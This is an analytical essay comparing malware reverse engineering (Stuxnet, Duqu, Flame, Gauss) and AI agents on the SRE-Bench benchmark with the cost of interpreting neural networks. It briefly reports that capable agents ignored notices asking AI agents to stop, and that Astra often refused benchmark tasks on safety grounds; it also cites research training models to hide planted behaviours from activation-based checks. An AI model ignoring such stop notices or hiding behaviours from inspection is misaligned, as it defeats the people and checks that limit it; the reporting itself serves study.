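If a network's architecture corresponds to an interpreter, as in Olah's table, then a trained network most resembles a function translated into the instructions of a private virtual machine. An analyst who has worked out the interpreter can translate the invented instructions back into ordinary ones and continue as with any other binary. Interpretability researchers know the architecture from the start, so they never have to work out the interpreter, but they still can't read the network.

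The analyst also has an original program to recover. Removing the flattening from `total_debt` gives back a loop with a condition inside it, because that is what the protection tool started with. A trained network has no simpler network hidden inside it, so researchers who separate features in superposition are writing a new description of the network rather than restoring an earlier version.

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over reverse engineers. An ordinary network has no anti-debugging code, so they can record and change every activation without setting off a defence. Nobody designs new models to defeat the latest interpretability method, whereas Denuvo's engineers updated their protection to defeat each generation of cracks. But people who want an unprotected game can often wait until the publisher removes Denuvo, and waiting won't produce a readable version of a network.

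Interpretability researchers may also face an opponent, since training can make a network's internals harder to read. Petrowitsch and colleagues measured this effect when they trained models to hide planted behaviours from comparisons of activations.

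## How long an analysis takes

Obfuscation works by using up an analyst's time, but analysts rarely publish how much time they spend. Malware reports usually give dates and authors. The time between those dates includes waiting for more samples or for help from other experts, so a three-month investigation could have taken one person a week of work, or twenty people the whole three months.

### Stuxnet and its successors

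Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges by reprogramming the industrial controllers that ran them. The security company VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010, and Symantec published its main analysis, the *Stuxnet Dossier*, 105 days later, on 30 September. The dossier lists three authors and credits "numerous individuals" who worked on it over three months.

The working hours can only be estimated. Three people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks would have spent 1,560 hours, and ten people would have spent 5,200. These figures leave out other teams studying the worm at the same time. Langner (2011) complained that Symantec's February 2011 update confirmed, without crediting his team, findings they had published the previous November.

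More staff would not have sped up the parts of the Stuxnet analysis that depended on new samples or outside help. Stuxnet recorded the time and some details of the computer at each new infection, but Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that in September the company had too few samples to learn much from these records. By February it had 3,280 samples and could trace 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In September Symantec also didn't know what machinery the controllers ran. It identified the machines in November as frequency converters, which control the speed of motors, after a Dutch expert on industrial networks answered its public request for help.

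In February, Stuxnet's second sabotage routine was still unexplained. It targeted a different Siemens controller and relied on a block of data called DB8061, but the function that should have created this block was incomplete. The analysts could follow the routine through its eight states, including an attack of about seven minutes, but they didn't know what commands it would send. The explanation came two years later from an older copy of the worm. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe a version that was in circulation by November 2007 and attacked the enrichment plant by closing valves. The 2010 samples did not contain the missing data, so Symantec could not have recovered it by studying them for longer.

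The table compares Stuxnet with four other investigations. The sizes are approximate.

| Malware | Size | Authors of the report | Time from discovery to report | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Under 200 KB | Three at SRI International | 11 weeks | Who made it and why |
| Stuxnet (2010) | 500 KB | Three at Symantec, plus colleagues | 15 weeks | The machinery it attacked; the second routine |
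| Duqu (2011) | 230 KB (main file) | Three at Symantec | 4 days after Symantec received it | How it infected computers; the language of some of its code |
| Flame (2012) | 20 MB | Teams at Kaspersky Lab and elsewhere | Weeks | What much of the code did |
| Gauss (2012) | 2 MB with plug-ins | Kaspersky Lab | About two months | The encrypted payload |

Symantec could report on Duqu quickly because its analysts had already studied most of the code in Stuxnet. A university laboratory in Budapest sent them a sample on 14 October 2011. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere describe Duqu as nearly identical to Stuxnet but designed for espionage. Symantec continued the work after its first report and had reached version 1.4 by 23 November.

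Kaspersky's analysts understood what one part of Duqu did but couldn't tell which programming language it was written in, so in March 2012 they asked the public. Readers' suggestions led them to the answer within two weeks. The code was written in C, with a custom system for organising code into objects, and compiled with a Microsoft compiler. As with matching library code, the task was to recognise a pattern, and the quickest way to do that was to find somebody who had seen it before.

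When Flame was discovered, Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky said that Stuxnet had taken half a year to analyse and that fully understanding Flame would take ten years. This was a guess. Flame was 40 times the size of Stuxnet but probably less than 40 times as hard to analyse, because it included standard components such as a database and an interpreter for the programming language Lua.

#### The payload nobody has decrypted

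Analysts can understand all the relevant code in a piece of malware and still be unable to decrypt its payload, as happened with Gauss. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the malware takes pairs of folder names from the infected computer, adds a fixed value and applies the MD5 hash function about 10,000 times. If the result matches a stored value, Gauss uses the same pair of names to calculate the decryption key. One of the names seems to begin with a special symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help in August 2012.

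A fast modern graphics card can calculate roughly 100 billion MD5 hashes per second, so it could test about 10 million pairs per second. With a list of a million candidates for each name, it would take

10^12 pairs / 10^7 pairs per second = 10^5 seconds

or 28 hours. But suppose one name consists of eight unknown Arabic letters. There are 28^8 possibilities, or about 380 billion, and testing each with a million candidates for the other name would take 1,200 years. The main obstacle is therefore guessing which names to put on the list.

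Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky predicted in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that the payload would be revealed even if nobody ever learned exactly which systems it targeted. Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that a password-recovery expert released a free tool for cracking the encryption that December. More than 14 years after the appeal to cryptographers, nobody appears to have published a solution.

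### SRE-Bench

Old investigations can't show how long the same work would take with today's AI agents. Spence and colleagues spent over 5,000 expert hours building SRE-Bench, which tests agents on programs they can't have seen before. They wrote 19 private programs, averaging about 16,900 lines each, and compiled them in different ways, with and without protection, to get 262 binaries.

Each binary comes with six tasks that a program can grade. For a game, the agent has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. For harmless imitation malware, the agent has to write a tool that removes six kinds of damage without touching the user's files. The other programs are network software, file compressors and firmware for an invented chip.

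The first set of tests used the models as customers get them, with a limit of six hours and 500 steps per binary. The averages include only attempts that produced something to grade.

| Model | Binaries graded | Average score (out of 6) | All six tasks solved | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 18 | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 88 | $42.50 |
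| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 123 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 81 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 46 | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 61 | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 66 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% | 149 | $26.60 |

Astra is both the best and the fastest, but its average leaves out many hard cases. It often refused on safety grounds, and none of its attempts on games could be graded. Games were its weakest category in a second set of tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic ran internally without safeguards or budget limits. Astra fully solved 68% of the games in those tests on a single attempt, compared with 88% or more in every other category. The table shows the overall results at each model's highest setting.

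| Model | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries at its medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at its maximum, where it wrote about eight times as much. For most of these models, failing within a fixed reasoning limit is therefore weak evidence that they would fail with a higher one.

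#### Names, protection and choosing an answer

Stripping names cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71%. Three stronger models lost 10–15%, and Astra lost nothing. Compiler optimisation, which often makes code harder for people to understand, hardly affected the four strongest models. The weaker models seem to rely on names to guess what code does, much as people do when names are available.

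Protection had a larger effect. On binaries with otherwise identical settings, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra lost only 0.10 points, but it spent 1.5 times as much money per point. Spence and colleagues also added notices to politely ask AI agents not to continue. Capable agents ignored them, and one notice helped an agent find the protected code.

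Astra's 99.2% overstates how useful it would be in practice, because a private grader identified the successful attempts and an analyst with an unknown binary has no such grader. Of the 262 binaries, Astra solved 191 in all four attempts, 69 in some of them, and two in none. An analyst who picked one of the four answers at random would be right 88% of the time, no more often than with a single attempt.

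Agents can check their own work more often in some categories than in others, which may explain some of the differences between categories. An agent that has written a decoder for a file format can compress the decoded file again and see whether it gets the same archive, but the hidden behaviours in the games give no visible sign when they happen. Astra solved nearly all the file formats on its first attempt, which fits this explanation, but the study did not test whether the explanation is correct.

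There are no human solving times for comparison. The best direct evidence on speed still comes from the much smaller RPC and Secrets programs, where the leading agents were several times faster than the top people.

### Intezer's reconstructions

*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that researchers attribute to a Russian hacking group.

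The backdoor is the best documented of the three. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which compiled to 296,960 bytes, close to the original's 291,840. BinDiff matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. Intezer acknowledges that the BinDiff results are evidence only about the program's structure, so the team also compared the functions in a more readable intermediate language.

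The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add a text-completion feature. But Slack depends on a server that nobody outside the company can download, so the agents had to write a substitute based on network traffic and documentation. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps in features that rely on other parts of macOS. All three projects are good evidence of what agents can do, but Intezer did not publish the time or cost of any of them, so they don't show how quickly agents can do it.

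Intezer recommends obfuscation as a defence. The SRE-Bench results suggest that this would work against most of the models tested, but would mainly make the analysis more expensive for someone using Astra.

### What an explanation of a network costs

Interpretability researchers publish even less about their effort. In 2025, Anthropic's team reported that an attribution graph took a few hours to understand, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and that about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave them a satisfying insight. If each graph takes three hours, the average cost of one success is

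3 hours / 0.25 = 12 hours

This figure could be too high if researchers give up early on unpromising graphs. It could also be out of date, since AI agents can now do some of the reading.

There are no reliable figures in person-months for well-known circuits. One famous circuit, described in a 2022 paper, lets GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads. The paper has five authors but doesn't report how long the work took. Working time can't be reliably estimated from the number of authors, as with Symantec's three names.

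The cost of automated descriptions is much clearer. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features would cost $1,300 with an open Llama model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 0.1 to 0.6 cents per feature. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000. At the Llama and Claude prices, describing all 4.7 million neurons in a model like GPT-3 would cost between $4,000 and $27,000.

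The more careful descriptions by Tigges and colleagues probably cost more, because their agents ran experiments on each neuron. The extra work seems worthwhile, since a model using the descriptions could write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

People would still need a long time to use millions of neuron descriptions. Reading the label for each of GPT-3's neurons once, at ten seconds per label, would take one person 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

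### Both fields on one scale

A rough calculation can put these figures side by side, with some assumptions:

- A line of source code becomes five machine instructions, so an average SRE-Bench program has about 85,000.
- Half of Stuxnet's 500 KB is code, at four bytes per instruction, which gives 62,500 instructions.
- A weight counts as an instruction, because the network uses it for one multiplication.
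- Anthropic has not published the size of its models, so GPT-3 stands in for the network in the attribution graph.

In the last column, the meaning of "behaviour" depends on the case. For the experiment Votipka and colleagues cite, it is one short snippet. For Stuxnet, it is one of the roughly 20 functions that the worm's main file makes available to other code, each with its own purpose. For SRE-Bench, it is one solved task, and for the network, it is the answer to one prompt.

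| Analysis | Time per thousand instructions or weights | Time per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| People reading short snippets | At least 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Symantec on Stuxnet | 25–83 hours | 78–260 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench | 1 minute | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench | 13 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Attribution graph, counting all the weights | 0.0002 seconds | 12 hours |
| Attribution graph, counting 200 neurons | 9 seconds | 12 hours |

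The last two rows describe the same 12 hours of work. Dividing by all 175 billion weights makes interpretability look tens of thousands of times faster than Astra, which is misleading because nobody has understood most of those weights. If the graph contains 200 neurons, as the circuit for choosing a verb did, it involves only about 5 million weights, and dividing by those makes the time per thousand weights 36,000 times as long. Neither count is the correct one to divide by, so the first column can't be used to compare networks with programs.

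Even within software, the number of instructions is a poor measure of the effort an analysis takes. Malbear Labs' *Novel Malware Built to Survive the Analyst* describes a program of 80,000 instructions that hides its real payload in the numbers those instructions act on. An analyst who notices this can extract the payload without understanding each instruction, while one who doesn't could read all 80,000 and learn very little.

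The second column is more meaningful, but the behaviours differ too much for a direct comparison. Once an analyst understands `total_debt`, they know what it does with any list of customers. A researcher who understands one attribution graph still needs more graphs or experiments to find out whether the network answers similar prompts in the same way.

Some comparisons don't depend on these conversions. Astra was about five times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on the binaries each completed, and more accurate, though the two sets of binaries weren't identical. Spence and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's times on three compression programs. The model took 4.5 minutes on a new program of about 1,100 lines and 95 minutes on one of the benchmark's full-sized compressors, which have 12,000 to 21,000 lines. It took only 10 minutes on a lightly modified version of the public program gzip, because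 it had probably seen most of the source code before.

The gap between Stuxnet and SRE-Bench also seems too wide for the assumptions alone to explain. The two involve similar amounts of code, and even the lower estimate for Stuxnet is about 5,000 times Astra's 18 minutes. But Symantec's analysts also had to work out which questions to ask, and they spent much of their time studying infections and industrial equipment. The comparison therefore suggests that reading unfamiliar code has become much faster, but it doesn't show that an agent would have finished the whole Stuxnet analysis in an afternoon.

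### What automation has made cheap

Sorting known malware became fast long before language models. Kushner recounts in *The Lessons of Stuxnet* that automated methods replaced manual detection and could find 250,000 new malicious files a day. Checking that many by hand, at an hour per file, would take more than 31,000 people working eight-hour days. Spence and colleagues cite a more recent figure of 732,000 a day.

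Agents can now also do much of the detailed work that was left to people. Claude Opus 5.5 produced Rogue Authority's malware report *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026) after malware hunters had flagged the first sample. Claude compared five versions of a phishing kit and found that they all used the same small downloader, with different names, keys and servers.

Evidence from outside the file hasn't become similarly quick to get. An agent can read Gauss's decryption routine in minutes, but reading it doesn't reveal the missing folder names. An agent also couldn't have produced the older copy of Stuxnet or the code on Slack's server. Checking is quick when there is an automatic test, as in matching decompilation, but slow when somebody first has to create one. The 5,000 hours behind SRE-Bench went into producing private programs whose answers the graders already knew.

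In interpretability, computers can quickly record activations, estimate which neurons affected an answer and describe those neurons. Researchers can also automate some checks, such as predicting when a neuron will activate. Combining thousands of these small results into an explanation of a behaviour takes longer, as does testing the explanation on prompts where it might fail. Describing neurons faster doesn't shorten that work much, because a researcher with a correct label for every neuron in a graph still has to find out which ones the answer depended on, and whether the same ones matter when the prompt changes.
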